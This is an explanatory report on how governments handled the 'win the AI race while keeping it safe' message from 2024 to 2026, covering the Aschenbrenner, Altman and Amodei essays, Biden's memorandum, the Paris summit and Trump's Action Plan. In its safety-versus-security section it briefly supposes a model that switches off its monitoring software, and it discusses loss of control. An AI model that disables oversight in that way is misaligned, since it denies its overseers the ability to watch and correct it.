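# How governments took up the "win the AI race" message and what became of its safety half, 2024–2026

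## The two-part message and where governments stood at the end of 2024

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a matter of national strategy in about two years. The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2024, Britain and the United States each had a public institute to examine the most capable AI models, and President Joe Biden had signed a memorandum on AI and national security. A handful of companies, most of them American, built those models, and Chinese developers were working to catch up.

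In 2024 several people who ran such companies, or had recently left them, told governments that advanced AI is dangerous, perhaps catastrophically so, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead in building it and use their lead to make it safe. A lead is the time by which one side's best systems are ahead of its rival's, usually counted in months. This message can be called "lead-to-make-it-safe". Its race half is the claim that one's own side must stay ahead of its rivals, chiefly China. Its safety half is the claim that AI could cause catastrophe and that some of the lead must go to preventing it.

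Over the next two years governments came to talk a great deal about leading in AI. Whether they also took up the safety half of the message is harder to establish. The answer depends on what the message originally asked for and how much of it governments had already accepted by the end of 2024.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody published the message as a formal argument, so any numbering is a reconstruction. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

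1. Powerful AI is near. Systems that match or exceed people at most mental work could arrive within a few years.
2. Such systems are dangerous. They could help people make weapons of mass death, and people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop the systems themselves (loss of control).
3. Someone will build them. One country's restraint will not stop the others, and a treaty probably won't hold.
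4. If democracies have a comfortable lead, they have time for precautions. In a close race nobody has.
5. Democracies should therefore build up a lead, and spend part of it on safety.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. If the leading country pauses for six months to check that a new system is under control, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months, but a two-month lead leaves it four months behind. Officials with a two-month lead can work this out beforehand, so they probably won't pause at all.

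The subtraction assumes that the rival cannot simply copy the leader's work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord challenged this assumption directly, pointing out that Soviet spies had got through the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even laboratories guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak ideas fast enough to keep rivals close behind, leaving very little time for safety research. Hatz also describes a mathematical model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues that supports step 4 but weakens step 5. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, as the message claims, but investment in safety can also raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

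Steps 1 to 4 also don't explain why the leader should be a democracy rather than whoever is most careful. The argument needs a further premise, that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it to dominate its own people and everyone else. The main authors all supplied this premise in 2024. It is a reason to race by itself. A reader who accepts it can reject step 2 and still reach the first clause of step 5, but not the second.

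### Three versions from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the fullest version of the two-part message in "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript he released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing the manuscript for the website Lawfare, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

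Aschenbrenner (2024) made the strategic argument in one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because millions of automated researchers would speed up research of every kind. He compared the military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition crush the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might be as decisive, and might even let its holder destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

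He named two dangers apart from a Chinese victory. One was new means of mass killing, such as biological weapons cheap enough for terrorists. The other was that engineers might fail to keep control of systems smarter than themselves. To guard against the second danger, he wrote, the leader might have to delay by six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power from making systems stronger to alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. With a healthy lead, about two years by his estimate, democracies could "cash in" part of it for such purposes.

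Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty with China "fanciful" because a government that feared superintelligence enough to want a treaty would also have a strong reason to cheat: falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. Hatz reports a precedent that suggests such an offer could fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. In the view of Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

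Two of the chapter's claims are also in tension. Aschenbrenner argued that a few months might decide everything, and also that the leader should be willing to give up some months of its lead. Both can be true if the lead is long enough. If it is only two months, he expected that Americans would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", so by his own account the safety half depends on a longer lead, which the United States might not have.

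Seven weeks later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, addressed a much wider audience in the Washington Post of 25 July. *Who will control the future of AI?* (Altman, 2024) presented a choice between a global AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". Altman recommended that American companies protect their models and training data from thieves, and that the country build far more data centres and power plants and adopt a clear policy on exporting chips and AI systems. He also called for the world to find new ways to set norms for AI, "with a particular focus on safety" and with a role for poorer countries.

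Under that last heading he suggested connecting the new national AI safety institutes, and he wanted a continuing dialogue with China, which is more diplomacy than Aschenbrenner allowed. But the dangers Altman described in any detail were things authoritarian governments would do with AI, such as spying on their citizens and making cyberweapons. He did not mention losing control of AI or giving up any part of the lead. In an interview about the article, Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for safety laws, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), which agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but found the article too narrow to cover the full problem.

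*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024), a report for Fortune, summarized each of Altman's recommendations in a line or two. Its summary of the fourth kept the norms but dropped the words about safety, which had been a subordinate phrase in the original. One news summary from one weekend proves nothing about governments, but it illustrates how busy people can drop a subordinate phrase when they summarize.

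The third text, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), came in October from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose. It proposed an "entente strategy", a name Amodei took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply of chips, building up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would then use AI for military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it, the carrot. Eventually even its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the offer.

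Steps 1 and 2 are both in the essay. Amodei thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", and he wrote that most people underestimated how bad the risks could be. The second clause of step 5 is absent, since he described several uses for the coalition's lead but did not include precaution. This omission should not be given too much weight, because Amodei wrote the essay to describe what could go right and opened it by explaining that he and his company usually talk about the risks. But an official who read only the pages on the entente would have read about a race and the prize for winning it, with no instruction to slow down.

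The three authors also disagreed about how a lead produces safety, though none of them remarked on it. For Aschenbrenner, a lead mainly provides time for safety work, and using that time shrinks the lead. Amodei wanted democracies to lead so that they could set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic made the connection to safety explicit in a 2026 policy paper, arguing that the leader's rules and norms will help determine whether the technology is safe. On this view the leader doesn't have to give anything up, because safety follows from who is in front. Aschenbrenner also used the rule-setting idea, but he was open about how much of the lead safety would use up. A government can more easily adopt the version that requires no such sacrifice.

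The company leaders also asked governments to impose few requirements. In June 2026, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had already thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity, but had also thought that laws written too early would miss the real risks. It therefore asked only that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, Altman told lawmakers that the state should pay for safety testing and should not make companies wait for approval. A stricter version of the message, which made safety a legal duty on the leader itself, did exist in 2024. In "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, Cullen O'Keefe asked the democracies for three commitments: regulate the development of frontier AI (the most capable models at a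 given time) at home, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from countries that do not join.

### Danger without a race, and a race without danger

Much simpler messages were also circulating. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement drawn up by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains steps 1 and 2 at most, and mentions no rival or winner. The physicist Max Tegmark stayed close to this position in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, his 2024 answer to Amodei, where he wrote that in an AGI race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines". Another early reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, warned against treating a threat to humanity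 as a threat to one nation.

Messages at the opposite end describe a race in which the only danger is losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A later example is President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues respond that if an AI escaped control, the winning country would be no better off than the loser. They also doubt part of step 3, because China did not seem to them determined to race to superintelligence, even in 2026. Aschenbrenner had partly conceded this two years earlier when he wrote of what China would do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so the race he described was partly a forecast.

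These messages differ in what they imply if the rival gives up tomorrow. Someone who believed the pure race message would consider the problem solved. The signers of the extinction statement would be as worried as before. A believer in the two-part message would still face the hard part, making AI safe, but would now have time to do it properly. Few speeches fit one message this neatly, and a politician may praise safety in one paragraph and victory in the next without saying how the two connect. In those cases, money and rules are better evidence of what a government believes than the wording of its speeches.

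### Bletchley, two institutes and a memorandum

Official policy at first emphasized the dangers of AI more than the race. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there together with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, but none promised to slow or stop AI development.

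The summit also produced two AI safety institutes. Britain turned an existing task force into its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), and the United States announced its own the same week, placing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. Both were to test models before public release, but they needed companies' consent to get access. By December 2024 they had published joint evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, though, an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 legally required companies training the very largest models to report to the government and include the results of their own safety tests.

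That order also called for the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the document that links leadership and safety most closely. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, about two weeks before the presidential election. Its full title also mentions both the use of AI for national security and the technology's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) starts from the premise that advances at the frontier of AI would matter greatly for national security "in the near future", which is step 1 in official language.

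The first of its three objectives combines the two halves: "the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Elsewhere, the document gives reasons why leadership and safety support each other. According to the document, American leadership lets like-minded countries work together against "the risks of AI misuse and accidents", and if a country gave up its technological edge, safety and democratic norms would erode worldwide. It also describes building the means to test AI systems as essential "to preserving United States AI leadership", because the country had led in other technologies by developing tests and standards along with the products.

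White House officials presented safety as a way to support the US lead. In these passages, they do not mention that the two might conflict, for example if a precaution delayed development by some months. Their position is much closer to Amodei's rule-setting version than to Aschenbrenner's. It is defensible, since buyers and allies may well prefer products that someone has tested, but it does not settle what officials should do if a test result gives them reason to delay a release when they are under pressure to stay ahead.

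On the race side, the memorandum orders agencies to speed up visas for skilled foreigners, ease permits for data centres and power lines, and guard companies' secrets against foreign spies. On the safety side, it makes the American institute the main government contact for AI developers and tells the Department of Commerce to build a lasting capacity to test models before release, though companies' participation is voluntary. The tests cover a model's use in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, as well as its ability to act without human direction ("system autonomy"). The Department of Energy is responsible for testing for nuclear risks. Where appropriate, testers should also look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

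The document could be read in different ways that week, and even people friendly to it could read it as being about the race, before the change of president. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, stressed that keeping American leadership in the most advanced models would be "vital for our national security". Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed it as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously. In her last week in office, Vice President Kamala Harris also linked the public interest to American leadership when she announced an order on data centres and clean power. Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, recalled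 the vision of AI in the public interest that she had set out at the 2023 summit, and said that for it to come true, "it is imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI".

Biden's 2024 memorandum stayed in force for more than a year after he left office. President Trump signed a successor on 5 June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of Biden's restrictions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that it "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum because the older text had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates".

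### Safety and security

The memorandum's title uses both "safety" and "security", which have different meanings, and governments later emphasized security. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whatever the cause, including accidents, misuse, and systems that act against their operators' intentions. AI security, as governments have used the term since 2025, means protection against threats that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime and foreign interference. The two overlap considerably. For example, preventing a model from telling a terrorist how to grow a pathogen is a task for both. But a model that switches off its monitoring software without any criminal or spy involved is a safety problem, and someone whose job is to look for hostile people could miss it.

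"Security" had yet another meaning in 2024. When Altman called for robust security measures, he meant protecting data centres so that nobody could steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy. The memorandum has a subsection on foreign spying that addresses the same concern. This kind of security protects the lead. If one accepts step 4, it also serves safety, because a stolen model shortens the time available for precautions, but it doesn't make any model behave better. An official who promises "secure AI" may mean any of these things, and the only way to tell which is to look at the risks the official's staff actually work on.

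The 2024 text distinguishes between misuse and accidents, referring to risks from "deliberate misuse and accidents". Most of the tests it orders concern misuse. The exception is system autonomy, the item on its list closest to loss of control. What later happened to that item is a fair indicator of how broad a government's idea of risk has remained.

### Three fates and three tests

The safety half of the message could be dropped, narrowed or relabelled. It is dropped if the warnings and the work both disappear. It is narrowed if they continue for fewer risks, for instance if an institute still tests models for help with biological weapons but stops testing for autonomy. It is relabelled if the same people do the same work under another name. A government can narrow and relabel at once, which may look like dropping from outside. Both safety institutes took new names in 2025, but that alone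 doesn't show what happened to their work.

The five steps suggest three tests for telling these fates apart: does the government still name the danger, as in step 2; does it fund or require work on it; and would it accept delay because of it, which is what spending part of a lead means? Among the 2024 writers, only Aschenbrenner clearly passes all three, with his six months of delay. Altman and Amodei had both publicly acknowledged the danger and wanted some work on it, but neither wrote in his 2024 text that the leader should wait.

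A government can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose ministers in one country warn of catastrophe in every speech but fund no safety work. In another country, ministers never mention catastrophe, but public experts examine every new model before release. The first government passes the test of naming the danger and fails the test of work, and the second does the reverse. The second country's citizens will surely be safer next year, because examining models can reveal their faults. That is a reason to give the test of work more weight.

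It still matters whether a government names the danger. Experts who aren't allowed to name it will struggle to ask for money to study it, and when budgets tighten they may keep only the tests that ministers can explain. The government that warns has at least kept a reason to act, which a later minister could use. For the government that tests without warning, a lot depends on what it does with a bad result. If the company may release the model anyway, the test provides useful information but doesn't require anyone to give up any of the lead. If officials can hold the model back, the government has accepted the hardest part of the safety half, which is that it may lose some of the lead, even though it never talks about the danger.

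Willingness to delay is also the hardest of the three to observe. Governments seldom say what they would give up for safety, and for most of this period none had to choose publicly between a precaution and its place in the race. The evidence is indirect: a legal power to stop a release, a published threshold beyond which development must pause, or a postponement and the reasons officials gave for it.

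At the end of 2024, Britain and the United States both passed the first test by naming the danger, Britain in the stronger language of Bletchley and the United States in milder terms of misuse and accidents. Both passed the second by funding institutes that examined real models. Neither passed the third. An American company could refuse government testing, or do badly in it and still release the model, and the British institute had no power to prevent a release either. Later governments could stop naming the danger or cut the institutes' work, but they inherited no commitment to wait.

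## What leaders said at the Paris summit of February 2025

Three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, France and India hosted an AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, according to *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The revocation ended the largest developers' duty to report their safety tests. Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the summit on 11 February 2025, in his first speech abroad.

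The American lead in AI had also begun to look smaller. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Deutsche Welle).

### Vance on opportunity and danger

JD Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, spoke for about fifteen minutes and used the word "safety" five times, but never to propose anything. He opened by saying that safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" but that his subject was opportunity. He argued that governments are usually too cautious about new technology and that AI called for the opposite. He had four aims: American AI should remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice, regulation should stay light, AI systems should be free of "ideological bias", and workers should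 gain from the technology.

Vance treated the lead as something the United States already had. He said the country possessed every part of the technology, from chip design to applications, and that his administration "plans to keep it that way". Anyone who accepted both parts of the message would, once ahead, have to say how much of the lead should go to precautions. The uses Vance listed for AI were innovation, jobs, national security, health care and free expression.

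The best-known line of Vance's speech came about halfway through, in a passage on electricity, when he said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Countries would win it, he argued, by building power plants and chip factories. Altman had asked for power plants in 2024, and Amodei for a secure supply of chips, but both had also warned that AI was dangerous. Vance called for the same things but treated worry about the danger as a distraction from them. The line could be read charitably as mocking only hand-wringing, and not testing models or studying how to control them, but he didn't go on to name any safety work he would support.

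A little later, Vance said that demands for the strictest regulation very often came from companies already established in the market. If "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should find out whether the rules would help the public or the company. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford paperwork that would ruin a small rival, and may even welcome it. He had made a similar complaint about European privacy law a few minutes earlier.

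The argument is weaker as a reason to ignore warnings about AI, because a company can profit from a warning that is also true. The same executives also stood to gain from the race half of their message. The data centres and power plants that Altman requested in 2024 would help OpenAI, but Vance did not ask who would benefit from those. By 2025 Altman was no longer pressing for rules. Asked about regulation during the summit, he replied that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. If officials discount company leaders' warnings about danger but believe their claims about rivals, they will accept only the race half of the message.

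The one danger Vance described came from abroad. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch people and censor them, and authoritarian governments of stealing it to strengthen their military intelligence. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and keep adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He named no country, though Hallam thought he was referring to China. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei had all raised the same fear. That fear is about which governments have AI, and it leaves out the risk of a system that its own developers cannot control.

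Vance closed by describing the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, which he had held the day before. He said it had made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. He warned that if countries took the wrong approach to AI and chose "to hold ourselves back", they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, since a sabre does nothing unless someone wields it. Vance also presented holding back as the danger, whereas Aschenbrenner had thought a delay of six months might be needed to prevent a catastrophe.

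Vance conceded that none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters" and that the focus should be on opportunity. This kept very little of the safety half, because he did not say what the concerns were or offer any work on them, and he had rejected delay one sentence earlier. But he did not deny the concerns, which left some room for officials who wanted to go on testing models, especially if they could connect their tests to the adversaries he had described. In this speech, at least, the American position no longer included loss of control, and misuse remained a concern mainly when a foreign government was behind it.

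### Macron, von der Leyen and Modi

Europe had no lead to spend on safety, and its leaders talked about catching up.

French President Emmanuel Macron spoke to investors on the evening of 10 February, mostly about money, electricity and speed (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, which he thought comparable, for a country of its size, to recent American announcements. France had 35 sites ready for data centres and plenty of nuclear power, so he answered Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". "We are back in the race now," he said, and he promised to approve projects as fast as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral. He promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, but named no catastrophic risk. Laura Caroli noted in *France's AI Action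 Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that he had chosen these over fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas behind the European Union's AI policy since 2020.

He gave more weight to rules the next day, after Vance had spoken and left, though he also wanted less red tape. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He argued, Hallam reported, that people would reject AI as unreliable unless regulation gave them grounds to trust it. So his case for rules was mainly that they would help people accept AI.

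Macron told entrepreneurs at Station F, a Paris start-up centre, that if only the Americans and Chinese had champions, Europe might have the world's best rules, but "we won't have anything to regulate" (The National, 2025). This resembles Amodei's idea that whoever leads can set the terms, except that Macron counted the United States among the rivals. A French foreign ministry memo, however, lists the most extreme risks alongside deepfakes, fraud and stolen data as reasons for ambitious international action.

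Ursula von der Leyen (2025), president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. This came close to the first step of the 2024 argument. Aschenbrenner had treated such forecasts as a reason for both speed and precaution. Von der Leyen said Europe must "act and accelerate". She said that the AI race was "far from over", that global leadership was "still up for grabs", and that Europe's best chance lay in using AI in industry. She announced that the Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

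Unlike Vance, Ursula von der Leyen could point to a safety law. She said AI "has to be safe" and that the EU's AI Act would give 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. She added that safety was "in the interest of business", and then promised to cut red tape. Her reasoning resembled that of Biden's 2024 memorandum, but the Act was binding, whereas the memorandum's testing arrangements were voluntary. Europe therefore kept more of the safety half of the message in its laws than its leaders' speeches suggested.

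Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair, spoke just before Vance and hardly mentioned a race. In the text that his office, PMO India, published, he began with an example of bias. An AI program asked to draw someone writing with the left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because most of the writers in its training data are right-handed. His other concerns were lost jobs, cyberattacks, disinformation, deepfakes and energy use. He called for "collective global efforts" on governance and standards, and said governance also meant access for poorer countries, which lack computing power, skilled people, data and money.

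Modi also acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, a fear that neither Vance nor von der Leyen mentioned. He answered in one sentence that only humans hold the key to their shared future. That may reassure an audience, but he was assuming that humans will stay in control, which is what people who worry about loss of control dispute.

### The declaration and the two refusals

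Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English text from the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, "safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better international coordination. The practical results were a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory for AI's energy use and a planned network to study its effect on jobs.

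They wrote much less about danger. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as false or misleading content. Unlike the governments at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, they did not mention catastrophe. They also left out weapons and loss of control.

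Vance's speech cannot have caused this omission. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials were already arranging the Union's approval of the statement on 4 February, a week before he spoke. American negotiators may have influenced the drafting, but dozens of governments that did not share Trump's views were content to sign a text with almost nothing about severe risks.

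The United States refused to sign the declaration and, as the Law Gazette reported, would not say why. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes an official from a signatory country, present at the negotiations, who said that the language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS reported that the Americans also objected to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If these accounts are right, the refusal is weak evidence that the United States was rejecting the safety half of the message, because the declaration contained so little about safety.

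Britain's government said it had not signed because it felt that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter that July. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Taken at face value, these reasons mean that Britain stayed out because the declaration included too little about danger, or at least about danger to national security.

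There are reasons to doubt the official explanation for Britain's refusal to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Unique Tokens also quotes a person close to the government who thought the wording "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint. And the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a footnote limiting the declaration to civilian uses of AI, a limit Britain had accepted at earlier summits. That limit does not remove the security concern, since terrorists could misuse a civilian model. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.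 The official explanation does fit Britain's decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The safety report and the side events

The scientists who had expected to discuss severe risks did so mostly outside the main hall. A week before the summit, they had published the first International AI Safety Report, which assessed the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, coordinated the work of more than a hundred participants. CSIS describes him as "omnipresent" at the summit's side events. There were about a hundred of these, including some on loss of human control. The governments' declaration does not mention the report.

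Companies behaved similarly. Many of those that had made safety commitments at Seoul had kept them by February, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework in Paris. They showed new products instead, so anyone who followed only the speeches would have missed the safety work that was continuing.

A few officials were blunter than the leaders. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who oversees NATO's modernization, thought that people would eventually need some means of controlling AI, and that otherwise "we will lose control of everything". China announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though CSIS noted that it worked differently from the British and American institutes.

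### Who welcomed the turn

The R Street Institute welcomed Vance's speech on the day he gave it. It considered earlier summits gloomy and described Biden's policy as "fundamentally fear-based". It also made its own race argument, that if regulation weakened American technology companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap, and free speech and privacy would suffer worldwide. That concern is serious, but the description of Biden's policy is one-sided, because he had also made American leadership an aim.

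Michael Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift". He saw the British institute's new name as a sign that other countries were changing direction too. His interest was partly domestic, as states such as California and Colorado were considering AI laws that he compared to Europe's. He wanted Congress to adopt a single national strategy focused on opportunity instead.

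Amodei, who had urged democracies to seek a lead in AI four months earlier, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. CSIS reports both reactions and adds that many groups had left Bletchley enthusiastic and were now extremely disappointed. Earlier that month, on 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had thanked Macron for emphasising action and for building on Bletchley and Seoul, evidently hoping for action on the risks that those summits had identified.

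Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing at the University of Oxford in *Expert Comment*, also thought that leaders had missed an opportunity, in their case for global governance, but they welcomed the declaration's move away from the "AI safety" framing. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation and technology, made the more common complaint that competition and growth had displaced safety. Supporters and opponents of the shift away from safety therefore agreed that it had happened, but disagreed about what governments had given up and whether it was worth keeping.

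### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits' titles are poor evidence of when the emphasis on safety changed, though Vance took the first summit's title as a summary of its purpose and many commentators measured the change in Paris by the change of name. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the meeting in South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024 was called just the "AI Seoul Summit". The word "safety" had thus left the title nine months before Paris, yet companies made their commitments on frontier AI safety in Seoul. At the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, von der Leyen told the audience that they were attending "the third Summit on AI safety".

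A summit's title shows what its host wants people to notice, and France wanted investment and a large meeting. According to CSIS, Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people from 30 countries with more advanced AI, while France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Many of the added countries had no frontier developers to restrain and were more worried about being left without AI. A declaration they could all sign was likely to give more space to access than to loss of control, whatever happened between Washington and Beijing. The larger guest list was therefore one reason safety got less attention in Paris.

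In *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, Modi (2025) offered to host the next summit, although some European officials were wondering whether to hold any more. India held it in New Delhi in February 2026 as the "India AI Impact Summit". According to the summary by PMO India (2026), Modi told the leaders there that AI was a shared resource for humanity's welfare and that they could turn disruption into humanity's "greatest opportunity". The new title matched what he had asked for in Paris, where he had also put access and public benefit first, so it is not evidence that India had changed its mind about AI's dangers.

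## What the US AI Action Plan kept and what it left out

Vance's speech in Paris stated the Trump administration's intent, and four documents set out its AI policy for 2025: a January order that made AI dominance the national aim, the AI Action Plan of July, a November order on AI for science, and a December order against state AI laws. All four describe a race or a bid for dominance. Only the plan deals with safety at any length, and it contains more safety work than Vance's speech had suggested.

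Trump himself had expressed both halves of the 2024 message. In the Semafor article *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Smith (2025) recalls Trump's conversation that year with the YouTuber Logan Paul. Trump worried that a deepfake, a convincing fake recording, could start a nuclear war. He said AI was coming anyway, so the United States had to get ahead of China, but he also called for great care with the technology.

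### Dominance becomes the aim

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a short order of his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The new order set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only flaw in AI systems it mentions is ideological bias.

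Aschenbrenner argued that the US should build a lead in AI and then give up part of it to make time for safety work. Trump's order has purposes besides dominance, but its policy of sustaining and enhancing a lead leaves little room for giving any of it up.

The order gave the president's advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency 180 days to produce a plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. The review should have covered the October 2024 memorandum, which Biden's order had called for. Yet the memorandum remained in force until June 2026, overlapping with the Action Plan for more than ten months, though agencies may not have still been following it.

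### What kind of document the plan is

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

The Washington think tank CNAS reprinted the plan's introduction with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the introduction, White House officials compared the contest to the space race and predicted that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This resembles Amodei's idea that the leader can set the terms. Anthropic later connected those standards to safety, but the officials did not. They called Biden's actions on AI "dangerous" but did not use the word for AI itself.

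Risk is the last of three general principles in the plan's introduction, after American workers and freedom from ideological bias. Under this principle, the country must keep its technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The second phrase is broad enough to include loss of control, but the only action it requires is monitoring.

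The introduction describes the plan's contents as "policy recommendations", and each topic ends with a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency that ignored an item would therefore break no rule, and the plan sets no deadlines. Officials may well treat the items as instructions anyway, because a president's recommendations to his own agencies carry weight.

### Five kinds of safety work

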